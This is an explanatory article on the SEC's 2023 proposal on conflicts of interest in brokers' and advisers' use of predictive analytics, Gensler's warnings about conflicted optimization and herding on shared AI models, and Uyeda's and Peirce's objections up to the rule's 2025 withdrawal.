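# Mark Uyeda and Gary Gensler on AI risk in financial markets

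## The three officials and the SEC's 2023 proposal

Gary Gensler and Mark Uyeda served together on the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, from June 2022 to January 2025. Gensler, who chaired it, warned of two dangers from artificial intelligence in finance. The first was that brokers and investment advisers would use software to steer customers toward whatever paid the firm best. The second was that many financial firms would come to rely on the same few models, err in the same direction at the same time, and help cause a crisis. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on the first danger. The rule did not address the second, although Gensler often raised both in the same speech. Uyeda and a third commissioner, Hester Peirce, voted against the proposal, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

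### The commission and its members

The SEC oversees the exchanges, the companies that sell shares to the public, the brokers who carry out customers' trades, and the advisers who manage money or give advice for a fee. It has five seats for commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. The president also picks the chair, who sets the agenda and directs the staff but has one vote, like the other commissioners.

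SEC commissioners normally vote twice on a rule. The staff write a draft, and a majority of the commissioners must agree to publish it as a proposal. The public then comments, the staff revise the draft, and the commissioners vote on a final text. A rule is binding only if it passes this second vote. The commissioners voted to publish the 2023 proposal but never voted on a final version.

Gensler, a Democrat, chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and swaps, from 2009 to 2014. He then taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-wrote a 2020 paper on deep learning and financial stability, so he was already interested in AI when he became SEC chairman in April 2021. He held that post until 20 January 2025. Uyeda, a Republican, had been an SEC staff lawyer since 2006, working for a time in the division that oversees investment advisers, and became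 a commissioner in June 2022. Peirce, also a Republican, had been a commissioner since January 2018. She had earlier worked at the SEC as counsel to Paul Atkins, who was a commissioner at the time and was later chairman when the SEC dropped the rule.

### The duties that already applied

Conflicts of interest are common among brokers and investment advisers. A broker paid per trade earns more when customers trade more, and an adviser who charges a percentage of assets earns more when a client moves retirement savings into an account the adviser manages. By 2023, US law treated such conflicts differently depending on whether a broker or an adviser was serving the investor.

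Brokers are subject to Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, only when they recommend a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer. The broker must then act in the customer's best interest and must not put the firm's interest first. The firm must also have written policies to identify its conflicts of interest and disclose, mitigate or eliminate them.

Advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty that covers the whole relationship. An adviser may not put its own interest ahead of the client's, and must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

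The gap mainly concerned brokers. A trading app can send a push notification that a stock on the customer's watch list has moved, list the day's biggest risers on the home screen, or display confetti after a purchase. Any of these may lead to a trade, but often none of them is legally a recommendation. Anti-fraud law still applied to such prompts, as did the rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, on advertising and communications with the public. But the duty to put the customer first did not apply to prompts that weren't recommendations. The SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, which Gensler gave on the day of the vote, made this gap its main argument for a new rule.

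Advisers' duty already covered nearly everything they did for a client. The SEC instead proposed to change how they had to address conflicts of interest, so that disclosure and consent would no longer be enough.

### From GameStop to the proposal

In January 2021 small investors, many of them using commission-free phone apps, drove the shares of GameStop, a struggling video-game retailer, to many times their earlier price. Several brokers, including Robinhood, then stopped customers from buying more. Congress held hearings, where most of the anger was about the trading halts, but members also asked about the apps' game-like features and advertisements aimed at particular groups.

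The SEC followed up in August 2021 with a request for comment on what it called digital engagement practices: behavioural prompts, tailored marketing, games, streaks, badges, leaderboards, and other design features meant to keep retail investors engaged. It received more than 2,300 responses, many on a short form for ordinary investors. The full proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), quotes several. One was from a professional game designer who had started as a value investor, drifted into day trading on the apps, and had friends who now talked "more like gamblers than actual investors". Robinhood commented that conflicts were not new in finance and that investors could navigate them given adequate disclosure. It also pointed out that the SEC had said Regulation Best Interest did not apply to a self-directed service like its own.

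These responses are evidence of what people worried about, but they do not measure how much harm the prompts did, because the people who answer a regulator's questionnaire are not a random sample of investors. The commenters who wanted action disagreed about its form. Some asked the SEC to explain when a prompt counts as a recommendation, which would have extended the existing rule to cover much of the gap, while others wanted new rules.

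In October 2021 the SEC's staff published their report on the GameStop episode, which listed four areas for the commission to consider. Gensler presented the 2023 proposal as a response to one of them. The proposal grew out of the 2021 request about app design and the tools behind it, but it covered almost any calculation that a broker or adviser used in dealing with an investor.

### What the proposal would have required

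The rule would have applied whenever a firm used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction". Both terms were broad. A covered technology was any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". This would have included large language models and neural networks, off-the-shelf software for drafting advertisements, and even a spreadsheet that used past correlations to suggest how a client should divide money between shares and bonds. It would not have included a web page that only showed an account balance or a chatbot that reset passwords.

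An investor interaction meant engaging or communicating with an investor, in person or on a screen, including advertising and trading in an account that the investor had left to the firm's discretion. The rule would have applied even if the technology did not reach the investor directly, as when a broker used a model to find an idea and then passed it on by email. It excluded purely clerical contacts, contacts made only to meet a legal obligation, and back-office work such as routing orders. For brokers, "investor" meant retail customers, but for advisers it meant every client and every investor in a fund that the adviser ran, so the rule would have reached hedge funds with no retail customers. Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes Rules on Broker-Dealer and Investment Adviser Use of Predictive Data* (2023), a law firm's summary for clients, notes that the rule left out advisers registered only with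 a state.

A firm inside this scope would first have to evaluate each technology, including every actual and reasonably foreseeable use. For a simple spreadsheet, reading through the factors might be enough. For something more complex, the SEC suggested that the firm's staff review the source code and data, or build in features that explain the model's outputs. The firm would also have to test the technology before launch, before any material change, and periodically after that, because a model's behaviour can change when it processes data unlike its training data. The SEC did not prescribe a method, but it repeatedly mentioned A/B testing, which here means running the system with and without a factor that favours the firm and comparing the results.

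The SEC conceded that this might not be possible with some systems. A firm that licensed a language model trained on much of the internet might be unable to tell whether its own interests figured anywhere in the data. That would not have excused the firm, which would have had to stop using the model with investors if it could not meet the requirements.

The firm used the evaluation for two tests. The first was whether the technology took into account any interest of the firm or its staff. If it did, there was a conflict of interest, even if that interest was one factor among thousands and had little weight. The SEC accepted that this would catch harmless cases, but argued that nobody could separate them from the rest without a broad first test.

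The second test was narrower and depended on the facts: whether the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. Suppose an adviser's model of a company shows both the client's likely return and the performance fee the adviser would earn. That is a conflict under the first test, but it passes the second if the client does equally well whether or not the model includes the fee. A model that rejects good investments because the fee would be too small fails. The SEC's most awkward example was an automatic message telling customers to "hold steady" in a volatile market, sent only after customers have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning money. The trigger is a proxy for the firm's revenue, but the SEC thought a firm could reasonably decide that the message passed if its main purpose was to stop customers from overreacting. A firm that could not tell whether it passed would generally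 have to assume that it had failed.

A firm had to act only on a conflict that failed the second test. It could eliminate the conflict, by ending the practice or removing its own interest from the calculation, or it could neutralize the effect. Suppose an app ranks funds by adding a fund's value to the customer to half of what the fund pays the firm. Fund A is worth 8 to the customer and pays 1, so it scores 8.5. Fund B is worth 7 and pays 5, so it scores 9.5 and ranks first. The formula includes the payment, which settles the first test, and the payment moves the worse fund above the better one, which settles the second. The firm could eliminate the conflict by deleting the payment from the formula, so that A leads by 8 to 7. It could neutralize the conflict by keeping the payment and counting the customer's value three times, so that A leads by 24.5 to 23.5.

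The counterweight can fail when a new fund is added, however. A fund worth 7.9 that also pays 5, for example, would score 26.2 and rank first. A firm that chose to neutralize would therefore have had to keep checking that the counterweight still worked. The SEC also described a stronger version, in which the technology always weights other factors so heavily that data favouring the firm cannot change the outcome. In the toy case, the payment could then only break ties, and neutralizing would differ little from eliminating. Alternatively, the firm could have used trained staff to screen the output before it reached an investor.

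Disclosure alone would not have satisfied the rule, because the SEC thought an accurate description of such systems would be too long, technical and changeable for investors to follow. The one exemption was for conflicts that existed solely because the firm wanted to attract new accounts.

The rest of the proposal dealt with documentation. Firms would have needed written policies describing how they evaluated each technology, its material features and conflicts, and how they applied the second test and chose a remedy. They would have had to review these policies at least once a year and document the review. Mayer Brown also lists the records they would have had to keep: an inventory of every covered technology used with investors, the test results, each determination and fix, any disclosures made to investors, and a log of occasions when the firm altered, overrode or disabled a system. Because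 the first test was so broad, a firm would have had to document many conflicts it was free to leave alone, which led to much of the later criticism of the proposal's breadth and cost.

The SEC offered one enforcement case as an example of the harm it had in mind. In 2022 Charles Schwab settled allegations that its "no fee" robo-adviser, an automated portfolio service, held a preset share of clients' money in cash because an affiliate earned revenue on it, and that Schwab had not told clients about the conflict. The example is fair, but the SEC brought that case under existing law, as a failure to disclose. The new rule would have mattered for a firm that properly disclosed the arrangement and kept it.

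All of these duties applied to each firm separately. Fifty brokers could have licensed the same model, tested it, found no conflict, and sent the same signal to all their customers without breaking the rule.

### Vote and withdrawal

On 26 July 2023, the commission voted 3–2 to publish the proposal (Powell, 2023). Gensler and the other two Democrats, Caroline Crenshaw and Jaime Lizárraga, voted in favour, and Peirce and Uyeda voted against. At the same meeting, Peirce and Uyeda joined the other three in backing a second proposal, which would tighten the conditions under which internet-only advisers may register with the SEC. The comment period on the conflicts proposal ran until 10 October 2023. The commission held no final vote on it while Gensler was chair.

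Gensler left office on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to the White House, and Trump named Uyeda acting chairman. Uyeda held the post until Atkins took over on 21 April. The proposal had stalled by then, but it remained formally pending until 12 June 2025, when the SEC announced its withdrawal, effective 17 June. *One Fell Swoop*, a note by the law firm Carlton Fields, counts 14 proposals that the agency withdrew in that release. The SEC's record of the withdrawal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and that any future attempt would begin with a new proposal.

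Peirce announced on 25 September 2026 that she would leave on 2 October (Volkova, 2026, *SEC Commissioner Peirce to leave agency*). Her departure left Atkins and Uyeda as the only members of the five-seat commission.

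## Gensler's case on conflicts of interest, concentration and herding

Gensler described both dangers at the National Press Club in Washington on 17 July 2023, nine days before the commission voted on the conflicts proposal. Columbia Law School's blog published the text as *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks About the Financial Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Gensler recalled that Isaac Newton had thought about both the apple and the cosmos, and he similarly divided AI's possible effects into "micro" effects on individuals and "macro" effects on the economy as a whole.

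### The individual investor

The micro argument starts from what Gensler called narrowcasting. A narrowcaster uses personal data to predict how each person will respond and picks the message, product or price to suit, rather than sending everyone the same message as a broadcaster does. It can do this for millions of people at little extra cost. Streaming services already choose films this way. Gensler thought narrowcasting could improve financial services and bring them to more people, but could also cost customers money.

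Buyers could pay higher prices, because a seller who can predict the most that each buyer would pay can charge close to that amount. Any shop might do this, but brokers and advisers have duties to their customers that shops do not. In their case, Gensler was concerned about the optimization function, the formula an AI system uses to score its options and pick the best. If the formula counts the firm's revenue as well as the customer's return, the system can act on that conflict of interest without any employee deciding to.

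In an example with invented numbers, a trading app can send a customer one of two prompts. A reminder to make a monthly deposit into an index fund is worth an expected 4 cents to the customer and 1 cent to the firm. An alert that a volatile stock has jumped is worth 2 cents to the customer and 5 cents to the firm, because it often leads to a trade. The app scores each prompt as the customer's benefit plus *w* times the firm's revenue, and sends the one with the higher score.

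| Prompt | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.25 | Score if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit reminder | 4 | 4.25 | 5 |
| Stock alert | 2 | 3.25 | 7 |

The choice changes once *w* passes 0.5. Below that, the firm's revenue is in the formula but doesn't affect what the customer sees. Above it, the customer gets the worse prompt and loses 2 cents. If the app does this to a million customers on each of 250 trading days, each loses $5 a year, which few would notice. Together they lose $5 million, and the firm earns an extra $10 million. A dishonest human broker can mislead only a limited number of people in a day, but Gensler warned in his SEC statement on the day of the vote that conflicts like this could appear "efficiently at scale" across a firm's whole customer base.

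Gensler used his own response to colour as an example. His mother dressed his identical twin, Rob, in red and him in green, and he suspected that he might now respond less well to green prompts. An app could detect this from his behaviour alone. Gensler asked whether it would then show him another colour because that was good for his investment decisions or because it was good for the firm's revenue.

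The example can also cover Gensler's "Rob-red, Gary-green" case if the figures for the stock alert assume a red prompt and this customer taps green ones half as often. In green, the alert is worth 1 cent to the customer and 2.5 to the firm, so with *w* = 1 it scores 3.5 and loses to the reminder. Once the app learns to show the alert in red, the alert outscores the reminder. The better the app can predict what this customer will tap, the more often the conflict of interest determines what he sees. Choosing a colour is also not a recommendation, so it falls into the gap that Gensler wanted the new rule to close.

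Gensler thought existing law already covered many other AI risks. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* (2024), a speech at Yale Law School, he used a scheme from the legal scholar Robin Feldman and Kara Stein, a former SEC commissioner, that sorts the harm an AI model can do by how far its user could have foreseen it. A firm that programs a model to defraud people has committed fraud, and a firm that recklessly ignores a foreseeable risk may also be liable. Liability for truly unpredictable harm is harder to determine, and Gensler left some of that to the courts, but he thought most opportunities for deception were still programmable or predictable. He did not accept that a firm could avoid responsibility because its model had learned and changed after release, since the firm had knowingly deployed a model that would do so. He also thought a broker was still responsible for a recommendation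 that its model hallucinated.

It is hard to dispute that a conflict can arise this way, but how often it does is less clear. Neither speech names an app that chose a prompt or a colour in this way, and Gensler worded the claim carefully, saying that a mixed optimization function "can lead to" conflicts and that investors "may suffer financial harm" when firms act on them. He could have strengthened the argument by pointing out that a firm knows within seconds what a trade has earned it, but may need years to find out what the trade was worth to the customer. A system that learns from feedback will therefore get much better feedback on the firm's gains than on the customer's, even if nobody intends to favour the firm.

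Caroline Crenshaw, who voted with Gensler for the proposal, later described a more basic problem in writing rules on AI. She told the SEC's AI roundtable in March 2025 that whenever she asked people in finance how they defined and used AI, "no one was on the same page", according to CFO Brew's *Reading between the lines at the SEC's AI in finance roundtable*.

### From a few base models to a crisis

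In Gensler's macro argument, the danger comes from many firms depending on the same supplier. It would remain even if every broker served its customers loyally, so the argument does not depend on conflicts of interest.

Gensler argued that training a large model takes so much data and computing power that the biggest developers have an advantage, and most financial firms will build on a base model that somebody else has trained. "A smaller asset manager can't build the big models," he told a conference, according to Futurism. At Yale he compared this with other technology markets, which had one leading search engine, one leading retail platform and three leading cloud providers. The cloud providers already had ties to the leading AI models. Microsoft had partnered with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, while Google had its own.

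Use of the models then strengthens the leaders. When banks and brokers run applications on a base model, they generate data that the developer can use to refine it, and the better model attracts more firms. Gensler expected models that also handle images and video to strengthen this effect, because they need even more data. This step in his argument holds only "if base models are training off of downstream applications", as he acknowledged. He also noted that writers, software developers and social media companies were already fighting over who owns such data. A bank can refuse to let its supplier train on its data, which would weaken the effect, but the cost advantage would remain.

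Firms that share a model may receive the same signal, and if the signal is to sell, they may sell together, which Gensler called herding. He applied the same reasoning to data aggregators, which gather and sell data. Two firms with quite different models could still make the same mistake if they bought the same data. He called such a market a monoculture, a farming term for a crop of identical plants, which a single blight can destroy.

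Gensler spent little time on the last step, from herding to a crisis, but the mechanism is familiar. If a popular model underestimates the risk of a type of bond, the firms that rely on it buy the bonds, the price rises, and the model seems to have been right. When borrowers start to default, all these firms want to sell at once and few buyers remain, so the price falls further than the defaults alone would justify. Firms that borrowed to buy the bonds must then sell other assets to repay their loans, and the losses spread to firms that never used the model.

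Gensler and Bailey (2020) had made much of this argument in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, before ChatGPT existed. Lily Bailey was then an MIT undergraduate and Gensler's research assistant. They wrote about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. It underlies today's language models, and finance was already using it to find patterns in data. They argued that its spread could make the financial system more uniform and more interconnected, and could leave gaps in regulation. In *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, an article for MIT's business school, Vereckey summarizes the five ways they thought this might happen.

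The most direct route to herding is shared data. Gensler and Bailey gave the example of traffic data, where Google Maps, Google Earth and Waze, all from one company, dominate. They wrote that models built on the same data are likely to make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep". Another route is the design of the models. As a precedent, they cited the 2008 crisis, before which much of the financial sector had relied on three credit-rating agencies to judge complex bundles of debt. They also thought that lightly regulated start-ups would adopt deep learning faster than large banks and might win business from them as a result. Models at different firms might learn to coordinate with each other, and regulators might find out only afterwards.

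The fifth route, user interfaces, connects the two levels of Gensler's argument. If many firms offer their clients similar chatbots for investment advice, the clients may herd. Even a chatbot with no conflict of interest could lead a million people to buy the same fund.

Gensler and Bailey also thought regulators would have trouble foreseeing these problems, because deep learning is hard to interpret. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes them as saying that nobody would use deep learning if its predictions were explainable. That is an exaggeration, but a supervisor who cannot work out why a model makes its predictions would also struggle to tell whether two models will fail under the same conditions.

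The paper describes possible dangers but does not estimate how likely they are. Gensler and Bailey wrote "we hypothesize" in a passage that Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* quotes. A crisis of this kind also depends on several steps, most of which would have to occur. Two firms can use the same base model for different purposes, with different data and over different periods, and end up on opposite sides of a trade. They may also not use it to trade at all. Fortune (2023) reported that in the summer of 2023 Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater and otherwise an AI enthusiast, called picking stocks with large language models "hopeless".

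In *On AI in Finance*, a podcast interview from May, Gensler (2026) estimated that 80 or 90 percent of the AI in finance was still the older machine learning of 2015 to 2020. If that is roughly right, the part of his argument about base models is mostly about the future. But the part about shared data can apply before language models spread, because the older systems depend on data too.

### Why Gensler thought firm-level rules would fall short

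Regulators already had guidance on model risk management, which covers how financial firms should test and monitor their models. Gensler told the Press Club that this guidance would need updating, since most of it predated the new wave of AI, and that even an updated version would not be enough. Updated guidance would lower risk overall, but it would still deal mainly with the soundness of each firm.

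A second invented example shows what it would leave out. Suppose 100 firms each use a model that has a 1 percent chance, on any day, of wrongly signalling that they should sell. If the models fail independently, about one firm a day sells by mistake, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 firms use the same model in the same way, no firm sells by mistake on about 99 days out of 100, and all of them do on the other day. Each firm that tests its own model will find the same 1 percent error rate in both cases. Better testing might reduce that rate to half a percent, so the shared model would fail half as often, but all 100 firms would still sell together when it did.

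Someone would have to look across firms to see the difference, and nobody in the United States has that as their main job. Gensler raised this point with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis to bring together the heads of the main financial regulators. In the SEC's *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (14 December 2023), he told the other members that "the agencies around this table generally regulate particular entities or activities". One agency supervises brokers and another supervises banks, but a company that supplies a model to both is neither. Each regulator might therefore examine its own firms carefully and never learn how many others depend on the same supplier.

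Gensler said in an interview reported by The Hill that most regulation is about individual banks, funds and brokers, while the problem with AI is "horizontal". He said at an MIT forum that an AI provider on which many financial technology companies had built could become as important to the system as a stock exchange, according to a Politico report reproduced by MIT News. The SEC oversees stock exchanges directly, but Gensler did not propose that it oversee AI providers in the same way.

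Gensler proposed no rule on herding or concentration. He called for "new thinking on system-wide or macro-prudential policy interventions", meaning measures to protect the stability of the whole financial system, and told the council that its members would need to think about their firms' shared dependence on a model or data aggregator. Politico's *SEC chair Gensler on AI's threat to Wall Street*, the page for a podcast interview he gave while in office, summarizes his solution as regulators having to "band together in a new way". The SEC could not have dealt with the whole problem alone, but it could still have proposed that brokers and advisers report which outside models they depended on, which would have given the council information it could use. Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, complained that Gensler's warning had "largely gone unheeded", a criticism that applies to Gensler's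 own agency as well as to the others.

### The warning from 2024 to 2026

At Yale in February 2024, Gensler first used an example from the film *Her* that he has repeated since. In the film, a lonely man falls in love with an AI assistant and then learns that it is talking to 8,316 other people. Gensler asked the audience to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one base model or data source.

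Gensler's confidence that AI will contribute to a financial crisis has varied with the setting. In the Press Club speech, he said AI "may play a central role" in the reports that people write after a future crisis. Vereckey quotes him telling Bloomberg later in 2023 that AI could cause "the crisis of 2032 or 2028". After the March 2025 roundtable, CFO Brew quoted a stronger remark without giving its date, in which "the former chair" said he would be "quite surprised" if a financial crisis happened in the next 10 or 20 years without "some overreliance on one single data set or single base model somewhere". Gensler said this while he was still in office. Dunne's *SEC Chair Gensler warns AI left unchecked could initiate financial disaster* traces it to the podcast POLITICO Tech, and Startup Insider's *SEC chair Gensler on AI's threat to Wall Street* (2024) lists the episode under 19 March 2024.

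That version of the prediction is hard to prove wrong. If nearly every financial firm comes to use one of a few models, almost any crisis will involve firms that share a model, whether or not the model contributed to it. To support the prediction, researchers would have to show that firms sold together because they shared a model.

In the May 2026 interview, Gensler said that the 2020 paper "still has relevance" and that a shared model might be at the core of a crisis "maybe in the 2030s". He expected one or two language models to become dominant in each of the United States and China, but did not claim that this had already happened. He mentioned Gemini, Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic as models in common use. He still held that firms must put clients first and build limits into their optimization functions. A newer worry was that people who ask general chatbots for financial advice get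 inaccurate answers.

The interview gave more weight to a simpler danger. If a dominant provider goes offline, every bank and insurer that depends on it may lose the service at the same moment. This requires many firms to depend on the same provider, but they need not receive the same signal or trade alike, so most of the doubts about herding don't apply. In a later interview, Bloomberg's *Former SEC Chair Gary Gensler Talks SpaceX & Mega IPO Risks*, Gensler still warned that AI models could cause a "financial stability event".

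By November 2026 Gensler was in the news for a different argument, about how investors have paid for the AI boom. Wilkins (2026), in *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*, reports that Gensler told CNN he expected a retrenchment to begin before the 2028 election, and that the only question was whether the recession would be soft or "something more dramatic". According to *Agents of Tech* (Power and Consequences, 2026), a post on the site of the podcast that Gensler hosts with the economist Simon Johnson, he expected "some breakage" within 18 to 30 months. In May he had put the year's spending on data centres and related construction at $700 billion to $800 billion, and the revenue from it at perhaps a tenth or an eighth of that. An AI bubble could burst even if no bank or broker used AI, so a crash in AI shares would not by itself be evidence for his warning about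 herding.

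## Uyeda's objections and how Peirce's compared

On 26 July 2023, the day of the vote, Uyeda and Peirce both explained why they voted against the conflicts proposal. Uyeda's *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest* is short and mostly legal. Peirce's *Through the Looking Glass* is longer and angrier, and ends with ten questions for the SEC's staff. Both argued that the proposal covered too much, duplicated existing rules, dictated too much procedure and would discourage useful technology. Peirce also defended disclosure at length, which Uyeda did not, and questioned the SEC's legal authority and its cost estimates.

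### Spreadsheets, calculators and abacuses

Uyeda called the proposal "breathtakingly broad" because of its definition of a covered technology. He thought the definition could reach beyond the spreadsheets that the SEC had named to an electronic calculator, or a simple tool that shows how a client's retirement savings might grow under different mixes of stocks, bonds and cash. Even an abacus, he said, "might be legally subject" to the rule. A firm would then have to document why its calculator posed no conflict of interest, and might forgo automation to avoid the paperwork.

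The retirement tool is a strong example because it closely resembles the SEC's own spreadsheet example. The calculator is a weaker one because it predicts nothing until somebody uses it to make a prediction, and Uyeda claimed only that it "could qualify". The SEC expected simple tools to require little work, but a firm may have hundreds of them and would have had to find and document each one.

Some supporters of the rule accepted part of this criticism. NASAA (2023), the association of state securities regulators, cited both dissents when it warned that cautious firms could waste time on technologies "no one is worried about". It did not believe that the SEC meant to cover spreadsheets, although the SEC had said it would cover some. NASAA wanted to limit the definition to technology that could generate a conflict by the way it operates. This would include an app that learns to promote the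 fund that pays the firm most, but not a spreadsheet that an employee uses to look up fees before recommending that fund, because the employee creates the conflict. The distinction is sensible, but a firm would have to check a tool for possible conflicts before it knew whether the rule required that check.

NASAA also wanted the rule to be stricter in one respect. It proposed that any broker's technology that causes customers to trade should count as a conflict, whether or not its formula included the firm's revenue. NASAA was concerned that a broker might otherwise argue that keeping customers on an app is good for them because they spend more time thinking about their investments.

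Three law professors, Tierney, Langvardt and Edwards (2023), defended the broad definition in their *Comment letter of scholars of securities regulation, financial advice, and technology law*. They argued that a rule naming particular technologies would soon be obsolete, but asked the SEC to limit the definition so that it did not cover ordinary search engines. Uyeda also worried about obsolescence, and had said in May 2023 that "today's specific proposal will be tomorrow's outdated rule". A duty that does not mention technology would avoid both problems, and Uyeda thought the SEC had already taken that approach to conflicts of interest in 2019.

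### Whether the 2019 rules were enough

That year, the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, issued guidance on advisers' fiduciary duty, and introduced Form CRS, a short summary of a firm's services and conflicts for retail investors. Uyeda therefore called the new proposal "wholly unnecessary". Peirce agreed that the SEC could already pursue bad actors, and suggested guidance or a roundtable on AI systems that keep learning.

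Uyeda then qualified his argument by saying that if the SEC wanted to reach brokers' prompts that do not count as recommendations, it should have narrowed the proposal to that "perceived gap". This is his most constructive point, and it is hard for the proposal's supporters to answer because the proposal went far beyond the gap, covering brokers' recommendations and even advisers to hedge funds. It also weakens his own argument, because if a narrower version would have closed a real gap, the proposal was not wholly unnecessary. He did not describe a narrower rule or say that he would vote for one.

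The gap mattered in practice. NASAA pointed out that SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, had backed Robinhood in a Massachusetts court by arguing that the broker made no recommendations. On 5 September 2023 NASAA published a simpler solution, a draft model rule for the states that would treat a trade as recommended if it resulted from a broker featuring or promoting a security, strategy or type of account to a retail customer. The rule would have extended the existing duty to many prompts without defining technology, so it was closer to what Uyeda asked for than the SEC's proposal was.

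The word "duplicative" is inaccurate for advisers, because the proposal would have changed their duty instead of repeating it. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank that wanted the SEC to withdraw the proposal, more accurately called the requirement "at odds with existing standards of care".

### Procedure and cost

Uyeda also objected to the "highly prescriptive process" for evaluating, testing and documenting technology, which he thought would encourage firms to tick boxes instead of thinking about conflicts. Tierney and colleagues answered him by name, comparing the proposal to anti-money-laundering rules, under which each broker designs a programme to suit its own risks. The SEC would set minimum standards, and firms would decide how to meet them.

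The proposal did leave the method open, but it still fixed the steps, from testing before launch to the annual review. Peirce thought even the freedom over method was partly illusory. The SEC said a firm could choose its own approach "provided" that it found the conflicts in how the technology had worked and could work. A firm could therefore choose a reasonable method and still not know whether an SEC examiner would accept it.

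Peirce's best practical question was how a firm with a complex model could know that it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor, among thousands, that might bias the result in the firm's favour. NASAA replied to this kind of objection that firms should not be excused from the work because it was difficult, and that models can change after release. Both points are fair, but they do not answer her question. An A/B test shows the effect of a factor only if somebody thinks to remove it, and a firm may not know which of thousands to try.

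Peirce also doubted the SEC's cost estimates. For a firm with simple technology, the SEC expected 25 hours of work initially (about three working days for one employee) and 12.5 hours a year afterwards. For a firm with complex technology, it expected 350 hours (about nine weeks) and then 175 a year. Peirce could not reconcile these numbers with the process the SEC described, and asked the staff to explain what a typical simple firm would have to do. She offered no estimate of her own. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda talks AI and more* quotes Uyeda's warning that firms might spend "inordinate amounts of resources", but the quoted line gives no estimate either. The law professors were confident that the benefits exceeded the costs, but admitted they had no specific figures for what firms already spent on managing such conflicts.

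Peirce expected small firms to suffer most, because they have fewer people to do the work. The SEC had conceded that the rules "could" create barriers to entry, and she asked why it had not written "would". NASAA also acknowledged the burden on small firms and recommended giving all firms at least a year to prepare.

### Disclosure as a remedy

Peirce found the SEC's rejection of disclosure more troubling than almost anything else in the proposal. US securities law relies heavily on telling investors the facts and letting them decide. She thought the SEC now saw investors as "powerless pawns" who could not resist a well-designed prompt. She asked whether it would next make their investment decisions for them.

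Peirce took one footnote as a hint that some investors were especially vulnerable because of their sex, age, height or parents' education. The only claim in the sentence she quoted is that these traits help predict how people feel about risk. That is a reason to think that firms could use personal data to tailor prompts, but it does not imply that any of these traits leaves people unable to think for themselves.

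Peirce also overstated what the rule would have required. She wrote that a firm that found a conflict of interest would have to eliminate or neutralize it. She left out the second test, which would have required this only if the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. The summaries by Uyeda and the Cato Institute also omit this test. Firms could have kept other conflicts, subject to existing duties to disclose them. Peirce's argument therefore applies to fewer conflicts than she suggested, and disclosure is harder to defend as a sufficient remedy for those.

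The SEC had a practical objection to long and technical disclosures. It also had a psychological objection, which was that apps are always present, encourage habits and tailor their prompts to each user. Peirce concentrated on the second objection.

Tierney and colleagues added an economic reason. Most shareholders never read a company's reports, but professional investors do, and their trades move the share price until it reflects what the reports contain. People who haven't read the reports then get that price too. Brokerage has no similar mechanism. If a few careful customers read a broker's disclosures and leave, the app keeps sending the same prompts to everyone else. This is a better argument than the psychological one because it works even if investors are merely busy, but it does not show that eliminating a conflict is worth the cost.

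The professors listed Uyeda with Peirce among those who had urged disclosure instead, but he did not argue for that in his dissent. NASAA took a position between the two sides. It noted that Regulation Best Interest already required brokers to eliminate certain sales contests and quotas, so disclosure had never been the remedy for every conflict. But it thought some conflicts in software were plain enough to disclose, and asked the SEC to specify which ones.

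### Technology neutrality

The SEC's release, which Gensler voted to publish, described the proposal as "technology neutral". Peirce replied that the SEC's attitude was "not neutral, but hostile", and the Cato Institute called the rule "indiscriminately hostile" to almost all technology connected with retail investors. Much of this disagreement came from different senses of "neutral".

The proposal was largely neutral between technologies, since a spreadsheet and a neural network faced the same two tests, but it treated technology differently from people. Suppose an adviser recommends the firm's own fund, which pays the firm a higher fee than a better alternative would. If the adviser chose the fund unaided, existing law might allow the recommendation with full disclosure and the client's consent. If software put the same fund first because of the fee, the new rule would have required the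 firm to eliminate or neutralize the conflict.

The SEC justified the difference by the scale at which software works. Peirce objected that earlier technologies had also helped firms expand rapidly. But a telephone salesman still has to persuade customers one at a time. Scale is a reasonable ground for treating software more strictly, though the SEC should have said openly that it was doing so.

Peirce exaggerated when she accused the SEC of "banning technologies we do not like". The proposal did not ban any technology by name, although in practice it might have kept firms from using some unexplainable models with investors.

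The Cato Institute worried that investors would lose the benefits of technology. It cited surveys in which the share of investors trading on mobile apps rose from 30 percent in 2018 to 44 percent by 2021, and 79 percent of people who opened accounts in 2020 were still in the market in 2022. These figures are evidence that apps brought in new investors who stayed, but weaker evidence against the rule, because an app can be cheap and easy to use without ranking funds by what they pay the broker. The law professors saw no obvious reason why the proposal would end mobile investing.

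### Legal authority and fair notice

Peirce asked whether the SEC had the authority to regulate brokers' interactions with customers when the broker made no recommendation, or whether this was a "backdoor attempt" to expand Regulation Best Interest. The law professors pointed to section 15(l) of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the SEC make rules "prohibiting or restricting certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes". They thought this wording was clear enough, but warned that a court might disagree, since the SEC had recently done badly in several courts. No court ruled on the question, because the SEC never adopted the rule.

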